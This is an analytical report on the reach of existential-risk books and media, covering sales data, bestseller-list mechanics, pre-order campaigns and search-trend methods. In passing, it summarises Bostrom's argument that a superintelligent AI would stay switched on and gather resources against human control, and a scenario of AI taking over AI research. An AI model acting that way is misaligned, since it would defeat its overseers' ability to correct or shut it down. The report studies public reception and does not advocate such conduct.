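# How far popular books and media on existential risk reached the public and policymakers

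## The books, the campaigns and what counts as influence

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Until the mid-2010s, the people who wrote about it under that name were mostly philosophers and a few computer scientists, writing largely for one another. Since 2014, several books have introduced the idea to general readers, and nonprofits, publishers and film-makers have produced related interviews, websites, documentaries and YouTube videos. Over the same period, the United Nations, the UK Parliament and other public bodies began to use some of the same vocabulary. One development may have caused the other, both may have a common cause, or they may have little to do with each other. Most of the available numbers (copies sold, videos watched, footnotes in official reports) are consistent with more than one of these explanations.

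### Existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism

The usual definition of existential risk comes from Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, meant an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) sorted these risks into four classes. Humanity might go extinct, survive but never reach technological maturity, reach it in a dismal form that nobody can repair, or reach it in good shape and then permanently ruin its prospects. He noted that most discussion up to then had dealt only with extinction.

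Under Bostrom's definition, a nuclear war that killed 99 per cent of people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt, while a worldwide tyranny that killed far fewer and never ended could be one. This complicates measurement, because someone who tells a pollster they fear nuclear war has not expressed a view about existential risk in this sense, and many people who have never heard the term worry about extinction.

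Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017 for a stronger claim, that the value of what people do today depends most on its effects on the very long-run future. He later adopted the weaker definition, which he gave to Publishers Weekly in *Future People Count* (2022), partly because he guessed that most people, including policymakers and business leaders, would find it attractive, and he expected a lot of pushback against the stronger one. Longtermism and concern about existential risk often go together, but neither requires the other. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century has reason to prevent it for the sake of people already alive.

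Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping others. MacAskill helped to start it, founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, and co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises students on careers with a large social impact. Many of the people who wrote or promoted the books on existential risk belong to this movement. The circle is fairly small, so four books from it do not represent four independent views. MacAskill and Toby Ord, the author of *The Precipice*, wrote an academic book with a third philosopher, and Ord and Bostrom worked at the same Oxford institute.

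### Four books and an online scenario

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) is about machines that would greatly outperform humans in virtually every cognitive domain. Bostrom argues that such a machine would be very hard to control. A system can reach almost any final goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so a badly specified goal could be fatal even if it looked harmless. The book is demanding, and several reviewers complained about the prose, but it found prominent admirers. In his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Miles Brundage mentioned recommendations from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and Bostrom's own remark that his ideas had gained traction at major technology companies.

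Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covers the whole range of threats, from asteroids to artificial intelligence. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the main components are about one in ten for AI, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord's arguments for acting on these risks are only partly longtermist, since he also appeals to the harm that people now alive would suffer and to a debt the living owe to past generations. The United Nations later listed the book in the references of a major report, *Our Common Agenda*.

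MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes the general case for longtermism. He wants people to reverse climate change and avert the next pandemic, but also to make sure that civilisation could rebound from a collapse, to keep moral progress from stopping, and to prepare for a world in which the smartest beings are digital.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the most recent and bluntest of the four books, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with techniques remotely like today's. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on this danger, and Nate Soares is its president. They want governments to halt the general development of AI worldwide, and wrote the book "in the hope of rallying enough key decision-makers and regular people". A pre-publication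 campaign on their website let anyone who pre-ordered the book and sent in proof of purchase attend two online events with them. Like *Superintelligence* and *What We Owe the Future*, the book reached a *New York Times* bestseller list.

Books no longer account for the largest share of the audience. In 2025 a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a free online narrative of how AI systems might take over AI research and, within about a year, far surpass human abilities. In its summary, the project predicts that superhuman AI will matter more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted the summary and suggested that readers pass it on to newcomers and sceptics. After a few weeks, the project reported in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that the site had received almost a million visitors and one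 podcast interview had drawn 166,000 viewers.

Then 80,000 Hours made a video about the scenario. The team had hoped for between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and by the end of 2025 the video had 8.9 million. Viewers watched it for a total of 1.4 million hours, or about nine and a half minutes per view, which is 29 per cent of the running time. 80,000 Hours promoted the launch in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, so some of the first viewers were already connected to the movement. A second video by the team, on a different AI story, reached 2.7 million views.

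### From a sold copy to an adopted measure

For a book to change policy through its readers, several things must happen in order. Someone buys a copy, reads it, remembers it and changes their view. An official hears of the book or its idea, officials cite it in a document, and a public body adopts a measure. Each kind of evidence covers one or two of these steps.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | What it leaves open |
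|---|---|---|
| Someone buys a copy | Sales counts, bestseller lists | Whether the buyer read it; whether one buyer took hundreds of copies |
| Someone reads or watches | Page views, watch time, readers' reviews | Whether the argument sank in |
| People remember it | Awareness surveys | Whether they agree, or care |
| A view changes | Experiments, readers' own accounts | Whether the change lasts, and whether it matters to anyone in office |
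| An official hears of it | Speeches, debates, committee evidence | Whether the official does anything |
| Officials cite it | Reference lists, footnotes | Whether they needed the source to reach their conclusion |
| A public body adopts a measure | Laws, budgets, new offices | Whether the book had any part in it |

The top of the table covers reach, meaning the number of people who encountered a work in some form, including those who only saw coverage of it. The bottom covers policy uptake, meaning a public body's use of a work or its ideas, from a listed reference to a funded measure. Writers on the subject often move from claims about reach to claims about uptake without acknowledging the gap between them.

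Books with equal sales can differ widely in how many minds they change. In a hypothetical example, two books each sell 100,000 copies. Half the buyers of the first book read it and a fifth of those readers change their minds, which makes 10,000 people. Only a tenth of the buyers of the second book read it and a tenth of those readers change their minds, which makes 1,000.

In real cases, the chain breaks at every point. The producers of the 80,000 Hours video know how long people watched, but they have no good data on who the viewers were or whether the video changed what they did. Brundage complained that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas abounded despite all the attention to *Superintelligence*, so some people who had heard of the argument had heard a distorted version. Even praise is weak evidence of persuasion. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares carries an endorsement from Jack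 Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint AI Center. In it, he called for serious consideration of their proposals but said he was sceptical that the current course of AI development would lead to human extinction.

Worry also does not readily become a political priority. The AI Futures Project predicted that only 4 per cent of Americans would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, even though it assumed that AI systems would be capable hackers by then. It chose a low figure partly because the poll's results are hard to shift. Climate change, which worries many people, had scored 1 per cent the month before.

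Poor sales or low public awareness doesn't rule out influence on policy, because a book's ideas can reach officials without reaching the wider public. Ten copies in the right offices could be enough to matter, and a civil servant who never learns the book's title can still absorb an idea from a colleague who read it. Sales figures and surveys would miss both kinds of influence.

### How a book and a policy come to coincide

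If a government adopts a policy that closely matches what a popular book recommended, the match could have come about in at least four ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

The book may have influenced officials indirectly, by changing public opinion. This is what people usually mean when they credit a bestseller with political change, and it is half of what Yudkowsky and Soares hoped for. If it happened, opinion should have shifted before the policy did, and officials should have had some reason to notice the shift, such as letters from constituents or a press campaign.

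A book may influence officials directly if they read it themselves. This route doesn't involve the general public, so sales hardly matter. The actor Stephen Fry, another endorser of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader in the world until they had read it. The best evidence of this kind of influence would be an official's own account of what the book changed, ideally given before it was useful to be seen agreeing with the book. A mention in a speech is weaker evidence, because it may come from a speechwriter rather than from the politician's own reading.

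The author or the author's colleagues may also have advised officials directly. Researchers, advisers, funders and officials who influence policy through personal contact rather than through public opinion form an insider network. The *AI 2027* team used personal contact as well as publicity. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and the AI company OpenAI, and they invited people in AI policy to a tabletop exercise, a structured game in which participants act out a scenario as the main decision-makers. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page offers to run the exercise on request and points readers towards fellowships in technology policy. When the same people write for the public and brief officials, a policy that resembles their writing is poor evidence that anyone in government read it. The publicity may still have helped them gain access to officials,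 but it is hard to separate the effect of the publicity from that of the briefings, and often only the people who were present could do so.

Finally, an outside event may have changed everyone's views at once. *The Precipice* came out in 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews hoped that the pandemic would serve as a "warning shot" for worse ones. That year, governments could see that pandemics were dangerous without reading the book. An event can also prompt the book itself. MacAskill told Publishers Weekly that when the pandemic started he dropped everything and spent two years on *What We Owe the Future*. More recently, the film-maker Daniel Roher released *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which AI executives, researchers and critics describe the dangers of the technology. In the months after its release, a run of AI-driven hacks and other incidents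 further alarmed people who study the subject (Democracy Now!, *The AI Doc*, 2026). A comparison of public concern before and after the film would also include any effect of those incidents.

These routes overlap. A minister might pick up a book because an adviser urged her to, in a week when the subject was all over the news. To assess influence, researchers need to know the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the book or campaign. Suppose a health minister reads *The Precipice* in April 2020 and a year later funds a pandemic-preparedness unit. She would very probably have funded one anyway because of COVID-19. If the unit also prepares for engineered pathogens because she read Ord, only that extra task is the book's effect. Researchers can't observe what she would have done without reading it, so they have to estimate it, using experiments where possible and otherwise dates,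 comparisons and the testimony of the people involved.

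## Sales figures and bestseller lists

No country has a complete public record of how many copies each book sells, and publishers seldom release totals. For the four books on existential risk, the public evidence of sales consists of a few bestseller placings, some American retail data on *What We Owe the Future*, and the publishers' advertising.

### How publishers and retailers count copies

Publishers know how many copies they have shipped, but this can be well above the number readers have bought, because shops hold stock and can usually return what they don't sell. In Michigan Public's *What Bestseller Lists Really Tell Us About A Book's Popularity* (2019), Dennis Johnson, co-founder of the publisher Melville House, said he could check every account that had taken a book directly from him, but that there he could see only orders, not sales. Amazon and the big chains report their sales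 to publishers, but many independent shops buy from distributors, and some of those shops' sales never appear in the publisher's records.

The standard independent count in the United States is BookScan, a service now run by the research company Circana, which pays retailers to report their sales. It covers printed books sold in the country and leaves out e-books, audiobooks, foreign editions and copies that a publisher sells directly to an organisation. If a hospital orders 500 copies of a book on health care from the publisher, BookScan will normally miss them, but it should count them if the hospital orders through the bulk-sales department of a bookshop chain. A BookScan figure is therefore a minimum for total sales, and it can still include copies that no individual chose to buy.

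### How the *New York Times* ranks books

The *New York Times* ranks books by their sales in a single week, from Sunday to Saturday. According to an *Esquire* article excerpted on beSpacific, the newspaper collects figures from tens of thousands of shops and online retailers. It keeps its sources confidential to stop people from pressuring booksellers or buying their way onto the lists. Patrick Healy, the editor who oversees standards for the lists, said in Horowitz-Ghazi's radio report *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (2026) that the data cover most book sales in the country and that his colleagues analyse them so that the lists reflect "organic demand". Nobody outside the paper knows how they analyse the data or how much weight each shop gets. In a 1983 lawsuit, the *Times* argued that the list was an editorial product and not a mathematically objective one, and the courts agreed.

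Comparing the *Times* list with BookScan gives some idea of how much the method matters. The table below combines Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2022), which ranks BookScan sales for the week ending 27 August 2022, with the *Times* hardcover list dated 11 September, as archived in The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2022). The dates differ mainly because the *Times* posts each list online a week before printing it, as Locus' *Weekly Bestsellers, 29 August 2022* (2022) explains. Jared Kushner's memoir was new on both lists, which suggests that they cover the same week.

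| Author and book | Copies at BookScan outlets | *Times* rank |
|---|---|---|
| Kushner, *Breaking History* | 46,368 | 1 |
| McCurdy, *I'm Glad My Mom Died* | 22,762 | 2 |
| Patterson and Mooney, *Diana, William, and Harry* | 6,530 | 3 |
| Rowe, *Vacuuming in the Nude* | 6,368 | 14 |
| Maraniss, *Path Lit by Lightning* | 4,143 | 4 |
| Hegseth and Goodwin, *Battle for the American Mind* | 2,842 | 15 |
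| Buck, *Life on the Mississippi* | 2,805 | 8 |
| MacAskill, *What We Owe the Future* | 2,597 | 10 |
| Davis, *Finding Me* | 2,512 | 6 |

The table shows only the nine books that appear on both lists. The first three are in the same order on both, but the order then differs. BookScan's third-biggest seller that week, Matt Fraser's *We Never Die*, sold 18,811 copies and isn't on this *Times* list. Peggy Rowe's book sold more than twice as many copies as MacAskill's at BookScan outlets but ranked four places below it in the *Times*. The *Times* doesn't explain individual rankings, but it may have discounted some of Rowe's sales, or the shops in its sample may have sold the books in different proportions. Four books towards the bottom of the table sold within about 330 copies of one another, yet their *Times* ranks range from 6 to 15. A rank of 10 in a week like this one is therefore very weak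 evidence of whether a book sold more than its neighbours.

Making the list also takes fewer copies than most people would guess. In the World Economic Forum's *This is how big data can predict the next best-seller* (2018), the data scientist Albert-László Barabási described an analysis of every hardcover that made the *Times* fiction and non-fiction lists over most of a decade, 2,025 of them non-fiction. Most sold between 10,000 and 100,000 copies in their first year, and one memoir made the list despite selling fewer than 5,000 that year. A few thousand copies in a week can be enough in February or March, but 10,000 might not be in December, when people are buying presents. A quarter of the books appeared on the list for only one week.

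Barabási also found that sales peak soon after publication, so a book's chance of making the list comes almost entirely in its first weeks. Because the list ranks weekly sales, selling 6,000 copies in the first week will probably put a book on it in most months, even if the book sells only another 6,000 over the rest of the year. A book that sells 400 copies every week will probably never make the list, although it sells more than 20,000 in the year. Several books by the American pastor Timothy Keller had strong sales over a year without appearing on the list.

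### Pre-orders, separate lists and the dagger

Pre-orders concentrate sales further because the *Times* counts them in a book's first week of sales, so authors with organised supporters ask them to order early. When MacAskill announced *What We Owe the Future*, he told effective altruists that making the *Times* list would be "a huge win" and that pre-ordering was probably the most valuable thing they could do for the launch. He offered video calls to eight people chosen at random from those who sent in a receipt.

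MacAskill expected a place on the list to bring press attention and more buyers. He cited a 2004 study in which appearing on the list raised first-year sales by 13 or 14 per cent on average, and by 57 per cent for first-time authors. The larger figure didn't apply to him, since he had already published *Doing Good Better*. Barabási, summarising the research for the World Economic Forum, wrote that the boost mostly goes to unknown writers and disappears within one to three weeks. The direct effect on sales may have mattered less than the press attention, particularly if a book is mainly "an excuse to have a public relations campaign", in the words of Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of MacAskill's book.

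The *Times* also publishes several lists, so calling a book a *New York Times* bestseller doesn't show which books it competed against. Hardcover non-fiction has its own weekly list, and another combines printed books with e-books. How-to books have a separate category, and HowStuffWorks' *The Non-science Behind The New York Times Best Sellers List* describes monthly lists for more specialised categories, such as audiobooks and graphic books. *USA Today* puts fiction and non-fiction in all formats on one list. MacAskill advised supporters to buy the hardcover because it would improve his chances of making a list more than the Kindle edition would, and would persuade shops to stock more copies.

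A dagger beside a title on the *Times* list means that some retailers reported receiving bulk orders. It doesn't show how many copies were involved, who bought them or why. Laura McGrath, a Temple University professor who teaches the history of bestsellers, told Horowitz-Ghazi that the newspaper introduced the dagger in 1995. That year it came out that *The Discipline of Market Leaders*, a business book, had sold large numbers of copies to a firm its authors had hired to buy them.

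A title can carry a dagger even when bulk orders made little difference. The Republican National Committee paid a bookshop chain $94,800, probably for about 4,000 copies of *Triggered*, by Donald Trump Jr., and the *Times* gave the book a dagger. BookScan recorded 71,000 sales in its first week. There were reports of other bulk purchases, but every publisher whom Michigan Public asked thought he might have made the list anyway. A title without a dagger may also owe its place to organised buying. Johnson described services that calculate how many copies an author needs in each city and then place orders small enough not to look like bulk sales, such as 36 copies in an Atlanta shop and 21 in a Miami one.

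### *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill's book went on sale in the United States on 16 August 2022. It entered the hardcover non-fiction list at number 7, with a dagger, and fell to number 10 the following week. The British edition came out on 1 September, and booksellers have since marketed it as a *Sunday Times* bestseller.

On an online forum for effective altruists, users congratulated MacAskill and then asked how many of the copies the movement's own organisations had bought. A member of the promotion effort replied that bulk purchases made up a minority of sales. The organisers of a couple of MacAskill's events had bought copies for everyone attending, and several university groups had placed large orders in early summer for reading groups that autumn.

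The promoter also said that strong early orders helped to secure a larger first printing. The publisher had originally planned to print only as many copies as for a typical philosophy book, and a reprint could take more than a month. *Superintelligence* had run short of copies around its launch, which delayed deliveries, and MacAskill's team wanted to avoid the same problem.

A shortage can reduce a book's sales. Jennette McCurdy's memoir sold about 41,700 copies in its first week that August, 8,950 in its second and 22,762 in its third, and a lack of stock in the second week would explain the dip. But the same pre-orders could both secure a printing and help a book reach a bestseller list, and MacAskill had openly asked for them for both purposes. The word "minority" is also vague. Another forum user pointed out that it could mean anything from 1 per cent of sales to just under half.

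BookScan's figures allow a rough test of whether *What We Owe the Future* needed bulk orders to make the *Times* list. By 27 August, outlets that report to BookScan had sold 14,013 copies, 2,597 of them that week and 11,416 earlier. The book had been out for only five days before that week began, so most of the earlier copies were probably launch-week sales and pre-orders. This test assumes that all of them were, and that every bulk order went through a shop that reports to BookScan. If bulk orders made up 49 per cent of the 11,416, other buyers took about 5,800 copies. If they made up 10 per cent, other buyers took about 10,300. In the launch week, David Maraniss's biography of the athlete Jim Thorpe sold 4,958 copies and Rinker Buck's book about the Mississippi sold 3,057, and both were on the list. On these assumptions, *What We Owe the Future* would probably have made the list without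 any bulk orders, though perhaps not at number 7.

The launch-week edition of *Publishers Weekly*'s *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2022) fits badly with this calculation. It omits MacAskill's book, although 11,416 sales would have put it second and the title in 25th place sold only 2,062 copies. *Publishers Weekly* gave no reason for the omission. Its staff may have left out a title with large bulk sales, some data may have arrived late, or shops may have recorded many of the copies before the official publication date. Senator Tim Scott's memoir shows a similar gap. It first appeared on that list with 7,946 copies for the week, when BookScan had already recorded about 16,000 earlier sales. Until someone explains the discrepancy, both the estimate of MacAskill's launch-week sales and the conclusion about bulk orders remain uncertain.

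The later figure is clearer. The book sold 2,597 copies in its second week, down by more than three-quarters if the earlier 11,416 were all first-week sales. Sales of most bestsellers peak soon after release, so some fall is normal, and a campaign that moves months of demand into launch week will make it steeper. The second-week figure is probably a better guide than the launch to how many people were buying the book at that point without a deadline from its promoters, although press coverage was heavy at the time.

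### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out on 16 September 2025 and reached number 7 on the combined print and e-book non-fiction list and number 8 on the hardcover list. In its description, the publisher calls it an "instant" *New York Times* bestseller, which in the trade means that it made a list in its first week, but does not give the number of copies sold.

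*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* placed slightly higher on the combined list than on the hardcover list, which suggests that it sold unusually well as an e-book. The combined list adds e-book sales and includes books from other formats, so a title would normally place no higher there. To do so, this book had to overtake at least one that had outsold it in hardcover. An audience recruited largely online might be expected to buy e-books. However, as the 2022 comparison shows, very few copies can separate one place from the next on a *Times* list.

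Before publication, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, told effective altruists that American pre-orders count most towards bestseller lists. The employee warned that the lists' compilers can penalise bulk orders, such as those of more than 50 copies, but thought orders of around ten were fine. Anyone who wanted 50 copies for an office or a school could buy them at a discount through a separate channel. The employee also asked people to buy only copies that someone would read.

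That last request separates the campaign from the services Johnson described, which buy copies to reach a target. But the advice on order sizes has a similar effect on the ranking. If a hundred supporters each buy ten copies for friends in the same week, they add 1,000 sales to that week, and none of their orders need look like a bulk purchase. Some of those friends may read the book, but neither the sales data, the book's place on the list nor the absence of a dagger would show whether the 1,000 copies were bought this way or by 1,000 strangers who had seen a review.

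### Copies sold of all four books

Of the four books, only *What We Owe the Future* has a precise sales figure that is easy to find, and that figure covers twelve days in one country. No author, publisher or trade publication seems to have published a total for the other three.

| Book | Documented *New York Times* placing | Time on the list | Public sales figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | On a bestseller list | Unknown | None |
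| *The Precipice* | None | None documented | None |
| *What We Owe the Future* | 7, hardcover non-fiction | At least two weeks | 14,013 US print copies by 27 August 2022 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 7, combined; 8, hardcover | At least one week | None |

Hachette Book Group's publisher page for *The Precipice* relies on praise from well-known readers. Biblio's second-hand listing, *Precipice*, offers a copy from the fifth printing, so the publisher has reprinted the book at least four times. The reprints show continuing demand but not its size, because a printing can range from a thousand copies to tens of thousands. Weekly bestseller lists would also miss a book that sold steadily for years but never sold enough in one week to rank.

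The figure of 14,013 copies for MacAskill's book excludes the British edition, translations, e-books, audiobooks and almost all later sales, including those from the whole of the autumn, when he was still giving interviews. If the book followed the usual course of a *Times* bestseller, it sold somewhere between 14,000 and 100,000 American hardcovers in its first year, but this range is not a measurement of its actual sales.

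### Free copies

Sales figures include copies that readers received for free. MacAskill told university and local effective altruism groups that they could use funding to buy his book for their members, and his team handled central orders of 20 or more copies for the autumn term. He also directed organisers to EA Books Direct, where groups could order the movement's other books. None of these announcements included a total, and there seems to be no public count of how many free copies of each book readers received.

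Whether a free copy appears in the sales data depends on how the donor bought it. Buying 50 copies from a bookshop adds 50 to BookScan's count, while buying them from the publisher's warehouse may add none. A giveaway can therefore make a book look more popular with paying readers than it is, or distribute many copies that retail figures don't include.

A free copy is also weaker evidence of interest than a sale, because someone who pays $30 for a hardcover has at least decided that it is worth the money. Free copies may go unread, but so may purchased ones, and a student in a reading group has a deadline for each chapter, so some free copies may be more likely to be read than the average purchase. A free copy's influence depends mostly on whether the recipient would have bought the book anyway. Giving one to a committed effective altruist saves that person $30 and probably changes nothing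 else, whereas giving one to someone who has never heard of longtermism might introduce them to it.

### Estimates from online ratings

When no sales figure exists for a book, people sometimes estimate its sales from the number of reader ratings on a site such as Goodreads. The estimate depends on the ratio of copies sold to ratings, which nobody knows for these four books.

A hypothetical book with 6,000 ratings would have sold 30,000 copies if one copy in five leads to a rating, but 300,000 if one in fifty does. Both ratios are assumptions. The lower figure would be comfortably within the normal range for a *Times* bestseller, and the higher figure would be far above it.

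The ratio of ratings to sales varies with the audience, so better data on ratings wouldn't be enough to estimate sales. Effective altruists who read a book for a discussion group may be much more likely to rate it than people who receive it as a birthday present. People who borrow a book or get a free copy can also rate it without adding a sale. *Analyzing Social Book Reading Behavior on Goodreads* (2018) found that readers' behaviour on Goodreads can distinguish Amazon bestsellers from other books. This supports using such data to separate more successful books from less successful ones, but it doesn't provide a way to convert ratings into copies sold.

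Amazon's sales ranks have a similar weakness. In *Endo- vs. Exo-genous shocks and relaxation rates in book and music "sales"*, physicists studying sudden jumps in demand used the approximation S ∼ R^(−1/2), where S is copies sold and R is rank. Under this rule, a book ranked 100th sells ten times as many copies as one ranked 10,000th. The rule gives only this ratio, so estimating the number of copies requires knowing the sales of at least one book at a known rank. The researchers cautioned that translating ranks into sales was "not an easy task", partly because Amazon updated the ranks of popular and obscure books on different schedules.

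### Comparison with mass-market non-fiction

*The Let Them Theory*, a self-help book by the podcaster Mel Robbins, reached a very large non-fiction audience. It sold nearly 95,000 copies at BookScan outlets in one week in late January 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *First Week Sales of Onyx Storm Top One Million* (2025). That averages about as many copies a day as BookScan recorded for MacAskill in total by the end of his second week. By the spring, Robbins's total for the year had reached roughly 872,000, according to Publishers Weekly's *Suzanne Collins Has Another Hit with Sunrise on the Reaping*, and in July the book again topped the hardcover non-fiction list in Publishers Weekly's *Sales Snapshot* (2025).

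A self-help bestseller is a harsh standard for a book of moral philosophy. Another comparison is Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, which also had a technological subject and heavy press coverage. Publishers Weekly's *Elon Musk Can't Make Book Sales Better Either* (2023) reports that it sold more than 92,000 copies at BookScan outlets in its first week. That is about eight times the most that *What We Owe the Future* could have sold at those outlets in its own first week. Biographies and memoirs make up almost half of the non-fiction titles in Barabási's data, and science books only 1.1 per cent. MacAskill did very well for an author whose publisher had at first planned the print run of a typical philosophy book, but his documented sales were small beside those of the books that dominate the list. Even Robbins's 872,000 copies came to about one for every 390 Americans.

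## Search interest, page views and media coverage

Sales figures don't include the many people who never buy a book but hear its author interviewed, read a review or look up an unfamiliar word from the coverage. Search data, Wikipedia page views and platform view counts include some of them. Because these records are dated, they can show whether attention rose when a book came out, but they are much worse at showing why, since several of the books appeared within months of far bigger news.

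### How Google Trends calculates a score

Google Trends is a free tool that charts how often people search for a word or subject, but it doesn't give the number of searches. Google takes a sample of all searches, works out the term's share of them in each week or month, and rescales the shares so that the highest one in the chosen period becomes 100. If sₜ is the number of sampled searches for the term in week t and Nₜ is the number of sampled searches for anything at all, then

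scoreₜ = 100 × (sₜ / Nₜ) ÷ (highest value of s / N in the period)

Google Trends gives a score of 100 to the week when interest in a search term was highest, however few people searched for it, and rounds scores to whole numbers.

| Week | Searches for A | Searches for B | Score of A alone | Score of B alone | Score of A beside B | Score of B beside A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200,000 | 25 | 25 | <1 | 25 |
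| 2 | 800 | 800,000 | 100 | 100 | <1 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 400,000 | 50 | 50 | <1 | 50 |

People search for term B a thousand times as often as for term A, but the two series have identical scores when downloaded separately. Requesting both terms together puts them on a common scale, but rounding then removes all the variation in A.

The tool accepts only five terms per request. *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* (West, 2020) overcomes both limits by linking a rare term to a common one through terms of intermediate popularity. If B's peak is ten times C's, C's is ten times D's and D's is ten times A's, then B's is 1,000 times A's. Rounding errors multiply along the chain. A reported score of 10 could be anything from 9.5 to 10.5, so the true ratio in this example is between about 860 and 1,170.

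Scores for rare terms are also unreliable. Moon and Barlev (2026), in *Google search data for psychological scientists*, explain that Google draws a new sample each day and shows a zero when searches fall below an undisclosed privacy threshold, so a zero is a missing value. They downloaded each series on six different days and measured how well the copies agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement averaged 0.95 for series without zeros and 0.06 for series that were more than half zeros. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that an isolated spike in a rare term may not reflect any real searches. Daily figures for "longtermism" in a small country would therefore be almost useless.

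Since the score is a share of all searches, it can fall even when nobody has lost interest. If total searches rose by 25 per cent in a month because people were looking up a new virus, the score for a term with a steady number of searches would drop from 100 to 80. *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, the month the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic.

Searches for book titles are also hard to interpret. Someone who types "superintelligence" may want Bostrom's book or just the meaning of the word, and "precipice" is an ordinary noun. Google groups related searches into "topics" to separate such meanings, but Moon and Barlev point out that it doesn't publish its method.

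### Page views and article counts

Wikipedia publishes the number of times people open each article. These are absolute figures, unaffected by traffic to the rest of the site, so anyone can compare two articles directly. However, they count page loads, so a student who opens the article on existential risk five times adds five views. Google Trends, by contrast, removes repeated searches by the same person over a short period.

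Raw page views need some cleaning. Pew Research Center's (2026) analysis of Wikipedia excluded automated traffic and any page that got less than 5 per cent or more than 95 per cent of its views from mobile phones, a common sign of bots. It also excluded the article on Cleopatra, which had gained huge numbers of accidental views because Google's voice assistant used her name as an example query.

Pageview baselines can also change. *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews* reports that desktop traffic to Wikipedia fell by about a third between January 2013 and December 2014 as people moved to phones, and by half to two-thirds for many leading categories of article. *Superintelligence* came out in the middle of that decline, so an analyst who used only desktop views could mistake the move to phones for falling interest in the book's subject.

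Counts of news articles depend heavily on which outlets the researcher includes. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles about negative impacts of AI, of which 2,114 came from the United Kingdom. The *Guardian* published 803 of those, so leaving out one newspaper would cut the British count by 38 per cent. A single reporter can also affect the count. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites an earlier study of 3,098 articles from four outlets, of which one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200.

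Articles are also not independent of one another. Several Chinese articles and posts about *AI 2027* gave its length as 76 pages, although it has 71, which suggests that their writers copied from each other. Many of these pieces had hardly any views.

Yudkowsky and Soares's website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists 14 outlets that have mentioned the book, including CNN, the BBC and *War Room*, but doesn't separate reviews from passing references. Some of the attention came from the launch. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) mentions a long excerpt in *The Atlantic* and a place in AARP's preview of 32 autumn books. The list is good evidence that the publicity campaign reached major outlets, but it doesn't show how many people read or heard the coverage.

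### Finding a book's effect in a time series

An event study compares a measure before and after an event with a known date. For a book, the analyst averages searches or page views over some months before publication to get a baseline, finds the highest value afterwards, and counts the weeks until the figures return to their earlier range. The baseline period should end before the publicity starts, because a pre-order campaign can raise interest well before publication.

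The analyst also needs a comparison term that responds to the same general news but that the book shouldn't affect. The adjusted rise is then

(book's term after ÷ before) ÷ (comparison term after ÷ before)

If searches for a book's subject rise from 20 to 60 on some scale, they have tripled. If searches for the comparison term rise from 40 to 60 over the same period, general interest has grown by half, so the adjusted rise is 3 ÷ 1.5, or a doubling. For a book on AI, "ChatGPT" might serve as the comparison, since no book of this kind could have affected searches for it much. But "ChatGPT" is so popular that searches for the book would round to zero beside it, so the analyst would have to link the terms in the way West describes.

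The choice of baseline matters most when coverage of the subject was already growing. In one study cited in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, about 40 per cent of mentions of AI in articles from 1991 to 2018 appeared in the final year. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that several studies have found sharp increases in coverage more recently. If coverage after a book's release were compared with a flat average of past years, almost any book about AI would seem to have caused a surge.

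### *What We Owe the Future* and the collapse of FTX

MacAskill's book is the best available case, because effective altruists track their own web traffic and publish much of it. From April 2017 to July 2022, the homepage of effectivealtruism.org had between 10,000 and 20,000 views a month. The book came out in the United States on 16 August 2022, and in October the homepage had about 50,000 views, two and a half to five times the earlier level. An effective altruist who analysed the figures a year later presumed that publicity for the book had caused the increase.

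The time to return to baseline cannot be measured, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, 87 days after publication. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist, and people had expected its foundation to become one of the movement's largest funders. The homepage had 90,000 views in November and still had 37,000 in February 2023, but by then nobody could tell which visitors had heard of MacAskill and which had heard of the fraud.

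Google searches show more clearly when the surge ended. Worldwide search interest in "effective altruism" rose noticeably around the book's release, then fell back to the upper end of its earlier range before FTX collapsed, so by this measure the surge lasted less than three months. Searches for "longtermism" and views of MacAskill's Wikipedia article also rose in August, which fits the timing of the book well. But the homepage still had heavy traffic in October, when searches had subsided or were subsiding. People can reach a website through an advertisement or a link in an article without searching, and 80,000 Hours has said that its web traffic depends very heavily on its marketing spending.

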